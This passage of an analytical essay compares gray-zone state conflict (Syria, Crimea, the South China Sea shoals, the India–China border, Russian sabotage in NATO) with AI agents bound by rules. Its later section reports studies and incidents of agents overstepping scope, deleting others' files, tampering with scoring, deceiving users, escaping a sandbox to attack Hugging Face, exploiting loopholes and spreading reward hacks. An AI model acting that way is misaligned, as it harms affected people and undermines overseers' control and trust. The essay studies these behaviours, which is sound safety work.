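Julianne Smith, who held the same post under President Biden, objects in *Foreign Affairs* that NATO treats each incident in isolation instead of as part of a campaign (summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Russia's Gray-Zone Warfare Soon Won't Be Gray*, 2026). She thinks the allies have too often accused Russia and moved on. She wants a shared database of attacks by air, land, sea and computer, and a real threat of consequences.

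The two positions are closer than they look, because Whitaker's word "volume" suggests that he also adds incidents together but thinks the total is still too low. He did not say what total would be high enough, however, and without a shared record the allies cannot know when they have reached it. Smith's database would help them keep count, but deciding how many fires equal an armed attack is a political judgment.

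### The case for restraint and the case against it

The facts of several cases support restraint. A fast military response in November 2022 would have punished Russia for a Ukrainian missile. After the drone incursion of September 2025, Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, warned against walking into Putin's "escalation trap", while Tusk said Poland would not hesitate to shoot down aircraft that violated its airspace. A war with a nuclear power might also threaten a member's survival, which sabotage on this scale does not.

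The campaign may also be failing to achieve Russia's aims. The NATO official who spoke on 30 November thinks Russia wants to undermine support for Ukraine, prepare the ground for possible escalation, and spread alarm while interfering in elections. He saw no sign that support for Ukraine was falling as a result. Rutte argues that the best response to each attack is therefore to give Ukraine more weapons.

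That is a sensible response if the allies send more weapons than they would have sent anyway. Otherwise, Russia suffers no penalty for the attack. Moscow cannot tell which is the case unless governments tie a particular shipment to a particular attack.

Critics say mild responses invite more attacks. Fix and Harris think the muted political reaction in September 2025 may have encouraged Russia, even though NATO's pilots had performed well. Experts and diplomats made much the same complaint in Euronews' *NATO's deterrence increasingly undermined by lack of response to Russian 'hybrid' attacks* (2026). The NATO official argued that firmness calms things down by showing Russia that its threats do not work, and rejected the idea that it makes war more likely.

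The trend fits this view, since attacks increased while responses stayed mild. It would also fit a Russia that is doing badly in Ukraine and attacking Ukraine's suppliers however they respond. The trend can't show which explanation is right, because there is no way to observe what Russia would have done against a tougher NATO. One episode favors the critics. The *New York Times* reported in January 2025 that President Biden's aides had privately warned Moscow over the DHL parcels, and that the parcels then stopped, at least for a while. That warning concerned a kind of attack that could have killed hundreds of people, so a similar warning may not stop arson.

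Beznosiuk and Benson propose a graduated set of automatic consequences, such as sanctions, expulsions, cyber countermeasures or extra troops in the east. The penalty needed to deter sabotage depends on how often the allies can prove who was responsible. Suppose an attack brings Russia a net benefit of 2 units. If the allies always identify the culprit, a penalty slightly above 2 is enough to deter it. If they can prove only one case in three, the penalty has to exceed 6. Harsher penalties also make a mistaken accusation more serious, so better investigations would probably help more than tougher sanctions.

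Another weakness of a published menu is that Russia would know in advance how the allies will respond to each attack, and may decide that some attacks are still worthwhile. The allies could avoid this by promising a minimum response and leaving the maximum unspecified.

### Missiles in Poland, November and December 2026

Tusk had warned in September that Russia would strike NATO countries with drones or rockets and pretend the strikes were accidents. On 20 November, during a large attack on Ukraine, three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles came down in southeastern Poland, hurting nobody. Officials first reported two missiles and a drone, but investigators corrected this within days, according to Militarnyi's *Three Kh-101 Missiles Enter Poland on November 20* (2026). An armed missile of the same type had exploded in Poland four months earlier, according to YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland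 again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026).

Tusk called the incident an intentional provocation. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, also judged the missiles deliberate. One fell 35 kilometers from a military exercise by countries that support Ukraine. The institute warned that NATO risked raising its own threshold for a response, according to NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026). This is the usual danger with salami tactics. The missile's location is suggestive but does not prove intent, because a small error could send a missile aimed at western Ukraine into Poland.

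A Swedish pilot had NATO's permission to shoot down one missile but held fire because the weather was bad and he could not identify the target, according to the Ukrainian news digest *Три ракети Х-101 впали в Польщі* (h.ua, 2026). Poland now wants to intercept missiles 65 to 80 kilometers inside Ukraine. That would give defenders around six more minutes, given the missiles' cruising speed of about 700 kilometers an hour.

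Ukraine could consent to allied fire over its own territory, so the law is not the main obstacle to the Polish proposal. Some allies fear that shooting there would draw them into the war, and a missile over Ukraine may not be heading for Poland. Euronews' *Rubio meets NATO ministers amid deepening divisions over Russia* (2026) reports that NATO's foreign ministers were divided over the proposal when they met in Brussels on 2 December. The day before, Rutte had said that NATO was "imposing costs on Russia", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO ministers tackle escalating threats as focus sharpens on Russia and Ukraine* (2026). After the meeting, he said that all the allies saw Russia as a long-term threat, but he announced no agreement on where they would start shooting.

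## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the five confrontations. On the Himalayan border each state regards the other as the challenger, so that row covers both armies.

| Confrontation | Who drew the line | What it measured | Who judged a breach | How the challenger avoided it | How the defender replied | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's chemical weapons | President Obama | Moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons | The American president, who asked Congress in 2013 | Small attacks, then chlorine | A threat, a disarmament deal, and strikes in 2017 and 2018 | Syria gave up its declared arsenal but went on using gas |
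| Crimea | The UN Charter; no ally had promised to fight | Armed attack | Ukraine's government, then other states | It crossed the legal line but hardly fired a shot | Orders to hold fire, then limited sanctions | Annexation, and a full invasion in 2022 |
| The two shoals | The American treaty and President Marcos | Armed attack; the wilful killing of a Filipino | The Philippines, then the United States | Coast guard and militia ships, water cannon, ramming | Filming, escorts, protests and a supply arrangement | Unresolved; each side holds one shoal |
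| India–China border | Both states, in 1996 | Opening fire | Each army, on the spot | Clubs, stones, tents and blocked patrols | New rules for using firearms, then talks | A patrol deal in Ladakh and new tension farther east |
| NATO countries | NATO's members, in Article 5 | Armed attack, with no published definition | The victim, then all 32 allies | Recruited saboteurs and drones that may have strayed | Arrests, expulsions, air defenses and consultations | Still going on |

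### Five methods, and the cases that lack them

Challengers made each act smaller, spread their gains over a longer time, switched to means not mentioned in the rule, used agents other than regular troops, or kept the facts in doubt. Only the shoals and, less clearly, the campaign against NATO countries show all five methods.

| Method | Syria | Crimea | The shoals | India–China border | NATO countries |
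|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller acts | Fewer deaths per attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slower pace | No | No | Yes | Yes | Spread over years and countries |
| Other means | Chlorine | Surrounding bases | Water cannon | Clubs | Arson and jamming |
| Other agents | No | Partly: soldiers posing as militia | Coast guard and fishing crews | No | Recruited locals |
| Doubtful facts | Which gas, and who dropped it | Who the soldiers were | Who struck first, and whether on purpose | Where the line runs | Who gave the order, and whether on purpose |

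The switch to other means and doubt about the facts appear in every column. This is partly a selection effect, because nobody would call a state that attacked openly with its army a gray-zone challenger. Crimea lacks both methods that salami tactics require. Russia took the whole peninsula in less than a month, so the seizure counts as a slice only if the target is taken to be Ukraine as a whole.

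The choice of method depended on how the line was defined. Obama's warning concerned a type of weapon, so Syria gained by changing weapons but would have gained nothing by changing pilots. The border agreement forbids opening fire, so soldiers could use clubs without breaking that rule. NATO has to establish who was responsible before it can respond, which makes hired strangers useful. Marcos's line depends on a death, and China's crews have used force that has injured people but not killed anyone.

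Doubt about the facts does not have to last long to be useful, and in Crimea a few weeks were enough. In 2023 a Chinese-flagged ship dragged its anchor through a gas pipeline between Estonia and Finland and reached Russian waters before anyone stopped it. Diaz blames the failure to stop it sooner on the lack of an agreed response rather than a lack of ships.

### Shared lines and imposed lines

India and China both accepted the ban on firearms, whereas Obama, Marcos and NATO's members set red lines that their rivals had not agreed to. Either army on the border could enforce the ban by shooting back, so it needed no outside judge. Both governments could accept it because it limited how they pressed their claims but left the claims themselves alone. The supply arrangement at Second Thomas Shoal also limits conduct without settling the claims. A promise to stop advancing would have been much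 harder to obtain in either place.

Whether a line was legal or political made little difference to whether anyone enforced it. The seizure of Crimea gave Ukraine, and any state willing to help it, a strong legal case for using force, but none of them used it. The United States had no comparable case in Syria, yet it bombed government sites twice. Maass (2025) argues that international law helped to create the gray zone. He wants states to define "gray zone aggression" as a legal concept, criminalize its unconventional methods, and cooperate to identify and arrest those responsible. This would help against hired arsonists, whom police can catch, but much less against a coast guard crew that never leaves the protection of its own fleet.

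Syria's government crossed the U.S. red line on chemical weapons at Ghouta, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China has not killed a Filipino in these confrontations, and Russia has not openly attacked a NATO member. No ally was bound to defend the Syrian opposition or Ukraine, whereas the Philippines and Russia's NATO opponents are U.S. allies. This suggests that alliances restrain challengers, but five hand-picked cases cannot establish it. Differences in aims may also explain the pattern, since Russia probably wanted more from Ukraine than China wants from two reefs.

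### Two explanations of gray-zone conduct

A challenger that stays below a line may want to do more but fear the response, in which case gray-zone conflict is a sign that deterrence has partly worked. Or it may prefer small means because they take few resources and achieve enough, in which case it is getting what it wants and the threat of war is irrelevant to it.

*The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) formally models two explanations for a challenger's restraint. If fear holds the challenger back, it should act more mildly where the risk of war is greater. If small means are enough for its aims, its conduct should not change with that risk. The paper tests these predictions on Russian operations since the 1990s, using NATO membership as a sign of high risk. The tests covered 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018, according to a summary of the research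 on the website E-International Relations.

Russia intervened less intensely against NATO members. It tended to use cyberattacks and election interference where the deterrent threat was strong, and was more willing to use special forces where the threat was weak. The 2024 article concludes that NATO's deterrent threat restrained Russia "in part".

The summary illustrates the pattern with three countries:

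| Target | Relation to NATO | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Member since 2004 | Cyberattacks that overloaded Estonian websites |
| Ukraine, from 2014 | No guarantee, but borders several members | Seized Crimea, backed separatists, fought on a limited scale |
| Georgia, 2008 | No guarantee, and a NATO response was very unlikely | Invaded openly with massed conventional forces |

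It adds that Ukraine mattered more to Moscow than Georgia did, because of the naval base at Sevastopol. If Russia's level of force had depended only on how much it cared, it would have used more force in Ukraine than in Georgia.

These three cases are weaker evidence than they look. Estonia depended heavily on the internet, so a cyberattack there was easy and effective regardless of how NATO might respond. Georgia had separatist regions with Russian troops already in them, and Estonia had neither. NATO promised eventual membership to both Georgia and Ukraine in 2008, so placing Ukraine above Georgia rests on geography and the researchers' judgment. The ranking of violence is also debatable. Russia acted more openly in Georgia, but that war killed fewer than a thousand people, compared with about 14,000 in the Donbas by 2022. The 82 interventions are better evidence than three examples, though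 countries inside and outside NATO differ in many other ways too. The data also end before the recent wave of sabotage in Europe.

### When small means stop working

The two explanations have different implications for a defender that improves its defenses against small attacks. Suppose a challenger would gain 5 by using irregular fighters and lose 20 in a war with the defender's allies. If it would gain 8 by invading, only fear of the allies can hold it back. If invading would take so many resources that it would gain only 3, it prefers irregulars.

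| Situation | Gain from irregulars | Gain from invasion if held back by fear | Gain from invasion if content with small means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance that allies fight | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 30% chance that allies fight | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 30% chance, with better defense against irregulars | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 50% chance, with better defense against irregulars | 1 | −2 | −7 |

With a 30 percent chance of allied intervention, both challengers use irregulars, and an observer could not tell them apart. Better defense then makes the fearful challenger invade, because it no longer gains enough from irregulars, while the contented one keeps using them. A defender facing the fearful kind therefore needs to strengthen the larger threat as well, as in the last row.

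Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to Ukraine in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* on 16 January, less than six weeks before the invasion. The United States had committed $2.5 billion in aid since 2014, Ukraine's army had improved, and Russian subversion had pushed Kyiv toward the West. Russia could accept its loss of influence, continue a failing campaign or invade. They described the gray zone as a "second-best option" that Russia had adopted to avoid confronting NATO, and thought Ukraine's success there was making a larger war more attractive to Russia.

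The invasion fits this account but is a weak test of it. American intelligence had already reported a plan involving up to 175,000 troops. Russia also seems to have expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, which would have made invasion look attractive even if the smaller war had been going well. The front in the Donbas had barely moved since 2015, so Russia was losing politically more than militarily.

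Peter Schram, one of the four researchers, has also studied how a state tries to stop a rival's rise. He uses the term hassling for the limited use of force to weaken a rival before it grows stronger. For example, Israel used a cyberattack and an airstrike in 2007 to destroy a nuclear reactor that Syria was building. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) shows that such operations can prevent a larger war, because they give a state that fears a rising rival a less destructive option when it may otherwise attack while it still has the advantage. Schram includes Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014 among his cases. On that reading, Russia used limited force instead of a preventive war to stop Ukraine from becoming a stronger opponent.

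But skill at hassling can backfire. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) considers a rising state that must decide how much to invest in its future power without knowing how willing its rival is to hassle. In one numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is reluctant to hassle and an 80 percent chance that it is keen. A modest investment leads either kind of rival to hassle, but a larger one would lead the reluctant kind to go to war.

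At first, the rising state expects a payoff of about 0.40 from the modest investment and 0.36 from the larger one, so it avoids the gamble of investing more. When the rival becomes better at hassling, the payoffs fall to 0.17 for the modest investment and 0.24 for the larger one, so the rising state switches to the larger one. It now invests about a third more than before, and the chance of war rises from zero to 20 percent. Even the keen rival ends up worse off than it was before it got better at hassling.

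Schram also describes a case without war, in which better hassling makes the rival more predictable. The rising state no longer has to hold back for fear of an unexpectedly violent reply, so it can go closer to the rival's limit.

Schram's main historical example is Iraq. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days after Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors. Saddam later told an American interrogator that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he had worried more about showing weakness to Iran. Schram suggests that American skill at limited bombing led Saddam to expect more bombing instead of the invasion that came in 2003. A captured leader's explanation is weak evidence, though Schram also cites recorded conversations in which Saddam's advisers expected air strikes. NATO runs the same risk if it becomes known for reliable but mild penalties.

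### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller conflicts more likely, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each can use lesser force with more confidence that the other will not respond with full force. Snyder also saw an argument for the opposite, because fear of gradual escalation might deter small attacks. He thought the paradox was probably the stronger effect but needed heavy qualification.

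The paradox implies that nuclear rivals have more small conflicts than they would have had without nuclear weapons. This is a stronger claim than that fear of war holds challengers back, because fear could turn large attacks into small ones without increasing the number of conflicts. Nobody can directly observe how many small conflicts the same rivals would have had without the weapons.

Statistical studies disagree about the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons make major war between two states less likely but smaller conflicts more likely. Robert Rauchhaus found support for it in 2009 by comparing pairs of nuclear states with all other pairs. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found none in 2015 after accounting for earlier conflict, among other changes. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object that both studies used poor comparisons. A non-nuclear pair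 such as Botswana and Costa Rica reveals little about what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons. Nuclear pairs also differ from one another, and 25 of the 44 in Bailo and Goldsmith's own data, including Britain and France, had no military disputes.

They therefore built an artificial twin for each of three rivalries, a weighted mix of other pairs whose record of conflict had resembled the real pair's before both sides had nuclear weapons. Each twin drew on a pool of 17 to 27 candidate pairs, with data from 1954 to 2010. If the real pair later fought more than its twin, that would support the paradox.

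India and Pakistan fought more than their twin after 1990. China and India did not after 1988, and neither did North Korea and the United States after 2006, though the North Korean comparison covers only four years. Bailo and Goldsmith think the paradox may apply where the weaker state cares more about the dispute, as Pakistan does about Kashmir. But that is also true of North Korea, so the narrower theory passed only one of its two tests. Their data end a decade before the deaths at Galwan.

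More recent findings give the paradox somewhat more support. *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox* examines nuclear-armed pairs from 1950 to 2001 and finds that the ability to threaten a rival's existence emboldens a state to use force. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear Weapons and Low-Level Military Conflict*, compared the same countries before and after they acquired nuclear weapons. The weapons reduced challenges from non-nuclear states but did not seem to deter small disputes started by other nuclear powers. This failure to deter is a weaker finding than the paradox's claim that nuclear weapons cause additional disputes.

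In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think earlier results conflicted because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict. Their podcast interview with the Irregular Warfare Initiative includes proxy war, covert action and cyber operations in this category. They find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. If nuclear rivals respond to danger by getting others to fight for them, a count of clashes between their own armies would miss much of the effect. But great powers are more likely both to build nuclear weapons and to sponsor foreign fighters, so the weapons may not be the cause of the indirect conflict.

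People who apply the paradox disagree about what it predicts. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* contrasts two readings of the war in Ukraine. Andrew Kydd took the paradox as a reason to hope that the war would stay limited, while Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson used it to warn of a wider conventional war. The paradox also cannot explain gray-zone conflict in general, because Syria, Ukraine and the Philippines had no nuclear weapons of their own.

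### Telling fear from contentment

The most useful case would be one in which the risk of war changed while the challenger's aims and available means stayed the same. The railway that supplies Ukraine comes close. Russia bombs it openly in Ukraine but relies on saboteurs in Poland, although a missile could do at least as much damage there. Russia therefore would not choose sabotage for its effect alone. Russia is already at war with Ukraine, but its reluctance to be at war with Poland as well is what deterrence is meant to produce.

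China's conduct at sea gives some support to the other explanation, that states choose these methods because they take little effort or equipment, since China has used much the same methods against Vietnam, which has no defense treaty with the United States. That explanation cannot account for why nobody fired at Galwan, where shooting would have taken almost no effort or equipment. Syria's switch to chlorine fits both explanations, because the disarmament deal removed most of its sarin while the threat of force made sarin riskier to use.

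A challenger's response to failure is also informative, mainly when the challenger stays below the threshold. Escalation fits both explanations, since a fearful challenger may decide to take the risk, and one that was content with small means may find they are no longer enough. Continued restraint is harder to explain without fear. When irregulars were losing in the Donbas in 2014, Russia sent in its army. Russian sabotage has apparently also failed to reduce European support for Ukraine, but Russia has not openly attacked a NATO country.

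The next few years may provide a better test of why Russia has limited its use of force. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a forecast that Russia will probably make a limited incursion into NATO's northeast within three years, as the United States becomes a less reliable ally. If American commitment weakens and Russia then uses more force while its aims and army remain much the same, fear was probably holding it back. If it instead keeps to arson and drones, those were probably enough for its aims all along.

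## Whether gray-zone states are a fair analogy for AI agents bound by rules

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or placing orders. Developers want agents to pursue the goals people give them but never to break a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping to make biological weapons. Gray-zone conflict suggests that this combination could be risky, because an agent might treat a prohibition the way China seems to treat the threshold of armed attack, staying just short of it while still doing a good deal of harm.

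Few writers seem to have made this comparison directly. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closest. He had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and compared their conduct with Schelling's ideas, but he studied them as strategists rather than as agents bound by a prohibition. AI safety researchers have long discussed the underlying idea without applying it to states. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, called it the "nearest unblocked strategy". A capable agent will look for the most similar action still available if a programmer blocks the one it prefers.

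### The argument and its weakest premise

The analogy amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. An agent pursues a goal and looks for the actions that serve it best.
2. A rule absolutely forbids some actions and permits the rest.
3. Permitted actions serve the goal better the closer they are to the forbidden ones.
4. The agent is capable enough to find the best permitted action.

If all four premises are true, the agent ends up right beside the forbidden actions. The third is the most likely to be false. An agent correcting a spreadsheet gains nothing by getting close to biological weapons. The premise is more plausible for everyday limits on how to do a job, such as which files an agent may open, because ignoring them often makes the job easier.

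The third premise also depends on the agent's values. Suppose an agent can go any distance from 0 to 15, and a rule forbids going beyond 10. If the agent only wants to go as far as possible, it stops at 10. Suppose instead that it also cares about the harm it does on the way, so that it values going a distance *x* at *x* − *x*²/12. This value is highest at 6, so the agent stops there with or without the rule. If it cares half as much about the harm, the value becomes *x* − *x*²/24, which is highest at 12, so the agent again stops at 10 because of the rule.

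A rule may also forbid a particular means. Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways, worth 10 and 9 to it, and the developer forbids the first. The agent switches to the other and loses only 1. If the second way does as much harm as the first, the ban has achieved almost nothing. Syria's government made a similar switch when it replaced sarin with chlorine, although chlorine killed far fewer people.

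### Breaking a rule and keeping its letter

The analogy is about agents that obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, but most of the recent evidence is about agents that break rules outright.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios and that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

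An agent that reaches a goal in a way that undermines it may be following the letter of its rules, but the overall figure does not count such cases separately from other cheating. The estimates are also rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Even so, the differences between models are too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and cheated least, so greater capability does not always lead to more cheating.

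AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a stricter definition in its cybersecurity tests. It counted an agent as cheating only if it left the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when questioned later, they called it wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

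A gray-zone challenger would have stayed on the permitted side of such clear rules for fear of the consequences, but these agents had little to fear. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an open breach, with no attempt to stay below a threshold.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a research group that evaluates AI, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its scope and took steps to deceive. The deception suggests that these agents were not relying on a generous reading of their instructions, since an agent that believes it has complied has less to hide. The catalogue cannot show how common such incidents are, because it contains only those that somebody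 noticed and reported.

Fewer studies examine agents that obey the letter of a rule but not its intent. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models an ambiguous user request and other instructions that conflicted with what the user probably wanted. For example, a user might ask for "some" of something, clearly meaning more than one, and a model with a reason to give little could give exactly one. The study found that models selectively misunderstood such requests in favor of their other instructions.

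This resembles gray-zone conduct more closely than the cheating figures do. But the models were choosing between two sets of instructions, not pursuing an aim of their own. They also exploited a vague request rather than working around a firm prohibition.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model searched old versions of real regulations, in fields including tax, immigration, securities and healthcare billing, for ways to gain an outsized payoff while nominally complying. The researchers then checked whether the model's strategies used the same loopholes that regulators had later closed. This is a good test of whether a model can find real gaps, because the later amendments show that regulators thought those gaps mattered. But the test alone does not show that an agent would look for loopholes while doing an ordinary job.

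The best evidence that AI models switch to other shortcuts when some are banned comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent, and the remaining cheating shifted toward a different kind of shortcut.

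The bans therefore removed about three-quarters of the cheating, and only part of the rest fits the analogy. Kouremetis also found that four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. Some of those increases may be chance, because the 1,518 runs include only one attempt for each combination of model, task and instructions, and one extra case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

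### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne ran 21 simulated crises between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and then privately chose one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers.

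| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude's record looks much like that of a gray-zone state. It repeatedly escalated to threats of strategic strikes and stopped there, and Payne describes it as keeping a red line against total war. At low levels it usually did what it had announced, but once a crisis turned nuclear it often went further than it had said it would.

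This is limited evidence. Nobody had forbidden all-out war, so Claude was not obeying a rule, and it may have stopped short because it was winning its games with threats. The percentages also imply that each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, and zero launches in 14 appearances is consistent with a true rate as high as 19 percent. A model playing a ruthless leader in a war game may also behave quite differently when it is working for a customer.

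GPT-5.2 is more useful for judging the analogy. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, an agent bound by a true side constraint should keep to it even when it is about to lose. GPT-5.2's restraint was more like a state's, which lasts only while the state has little to gain from abandoning it.

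GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. Both times it reached that level, it had chosen a lesser nuclear option, which a random accident built into the simulation then escalated. The crews who dropped chlorine on Syria had similarly little control over the results. If one action in 50 goes slightly further than intended, an agent acting right at the limit of a rule has a 64 percent chance of breaking it at least once in 50 actions. An agent that keeps only to the letter of a rule therefore risks breaking it, even if it is sincerely trying to comply.

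In these games, threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and high credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of deterring it. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. If this holds outside the simulation, developers should not expect to manage AI agents by deterrence the way states manage one another.

### Where states and AI agents differ

| | States | AI agents | Effect on risk from AI |
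|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for restraint | Fear of a response | Training, which may instil a side constraint | Lower, if the constraint holds |
| Price of enforcement | Possibly a war | Retraining or withdrawal | Lower, until many people depend on the model |
| Interests of the enforcer | The defender loses from each slice | The developer may profit from results that agents get at the edge | Higher |
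| Experience of the line | A few crises | Very many training attempts | Higher, unless graders notice edge behavior |
| Aims | Usually include what the rule blocks | Depend partly on training | Lower, if training works |

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and contrasted it with a goal of minimizing violations. An agent with that goal would break a rule once to stop others from breaking it five times. An agent under a side constraint would follow the rule even then, and also when breaking it would bring a larger gain or go unnoticed. A gray-zone state usually has no such commitment, and advances when it expects a weaker response.

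This would make AI the safer case if developers could reliably train side constraints into their models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they can. It gave models purchasing decisions in which company policy required a certified vendor but another vendor was cheaper. Certain signals from the institution around the agents led them to treat breaking a categorical rule as one drawback among others, to be weighed against being helpful. The agents openly argued that breaking the rule was justified.

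Even a perfect side constraint is hard to apply to risky actions. If a rule forbids every action with any chance of causing a disaster, an agent can hardly do anything. If it forbids only actions with more than a 5 percent chance, an agent may take 20 actions with independent chances of 4 percent each. As with salami tactics, each action is permitted, but together they have a 56 percent chance of causing at least one disaster. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this objection to absolute moral rules in 2006.

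Enforcement is much easier for a developer than for a defender. In the salami example, fighting over a slice worth 3 would have lost the defender 10. If correcting a model loses the developer only 1, it should correct every breach worth 3, even if it expects no others. The developer can lose this advantage if hospitals and banks come to rely on the model. If withdrawing it would do 50 worth of damage, the developer is in the defender's position and may tolerate breaches it would once have fixed. The developer therefore has a strong reason to correct small breaches early and to keep a replacement ready.

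A developer may also be less willing than a defending state to enforce the rules. The Philippines gains nothing when another Chinese ship arrives at Scarborough Shoal, but an AI company can profit from an agent that finishes more tasks by working at the edge of the rules. The company and its customers may not notice the harm, especially if it falls on someone else.

Training also makes AI a worse case than gray-zone states. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar behavior more common. Suppose careful behavior earns a reward of 1, behavior at the edge of the rules earns 1.1, and each round of training scales each one's share of attempts in proportion to its reward. If edge behavior starts as one attempt in a thousand, it makes up half of all attempts after 73 rounds, which is more times than any state gets to test the same threshold. After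 145 rounds, it makes up 99.9 percent.

The same process can work in the developer's favor. If graders detect edge behavior one time in five and then give it no reward, its average reward falls to 0.88 and it gradually disappears. In this example, graders need to catch only more than one case in 11. But if they notice only the clumsy cases, the subtle ones will become more common. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misbehavior.

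Agents can also learn from one another without retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

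Those first-round cheaters were arguably following the letter of the rules, since they had heard that passing the tests was enough. The later results are more troubling. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen an empty record. States also learn from each other's successes, but slowly and from unclear examples. One agent's shortcut can reach hundreds of others almost immediately, and they will still know it even if it is rejected.

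### Values that keep an agent away from the edge

No rule about armed attack could change Russia's desire for Crimea, but a developer has some influence over its models' goals. In the earlier example, an agent that gave enough weight to avoiding harm stopped at 6, well short of the rule at 10. The large differences between models on Gray Swan's test suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal, though the test measures only what agents do, not why.

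It is less clear which values to give AI agents. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI system need not be especially safe if it follows standard versions of deontology, the family of moral theories that judges actions mainly by duties and prohibitions. Deontology looks like a natural choice because it forbids many kinds of harm outright, but neither morality nor safety guarantees the other, and he thinks developers should favor safety when the two conflict.

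One problem comes from the common deontological principle that causing harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. Some philosophers have argued from such principles that having children is wrong, because every life contains some suffering and nobody can consent to being born. Most people treat this argument as a curiosity, but a powerful AI system that accepted it might act on it, perhaps without breaking any of its own rules.

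In an online discussion of his argument, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI may be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering". He added that a rule's wording does not by itself determine how a deontological agent acts. States have the same problem with treaties, but their long shared history of practice narrows the plausible readings. A new kind of agent may find a reading that no human lawyer has considered.

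D'Alessandro's objection is stronger against a complete moral theory than against a short list of prohibitions. An agent can follow a ban on helping to build biological weapons without working out the ethics of having children. But a short list omits most harmful actions, so something else has to govern the agent's conduct near the limits of what the list prohibits.

### Two ways to combine fixed limits with judgment

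Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both combine firm limits with broader guidance.

In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude. Most of it describes factors Claude should weigh in reaching an overall judgment, but it also includes a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do. In its announcement, Anthropic said that bright lines can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but that people can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It therefore reserves them for especially serious matters.

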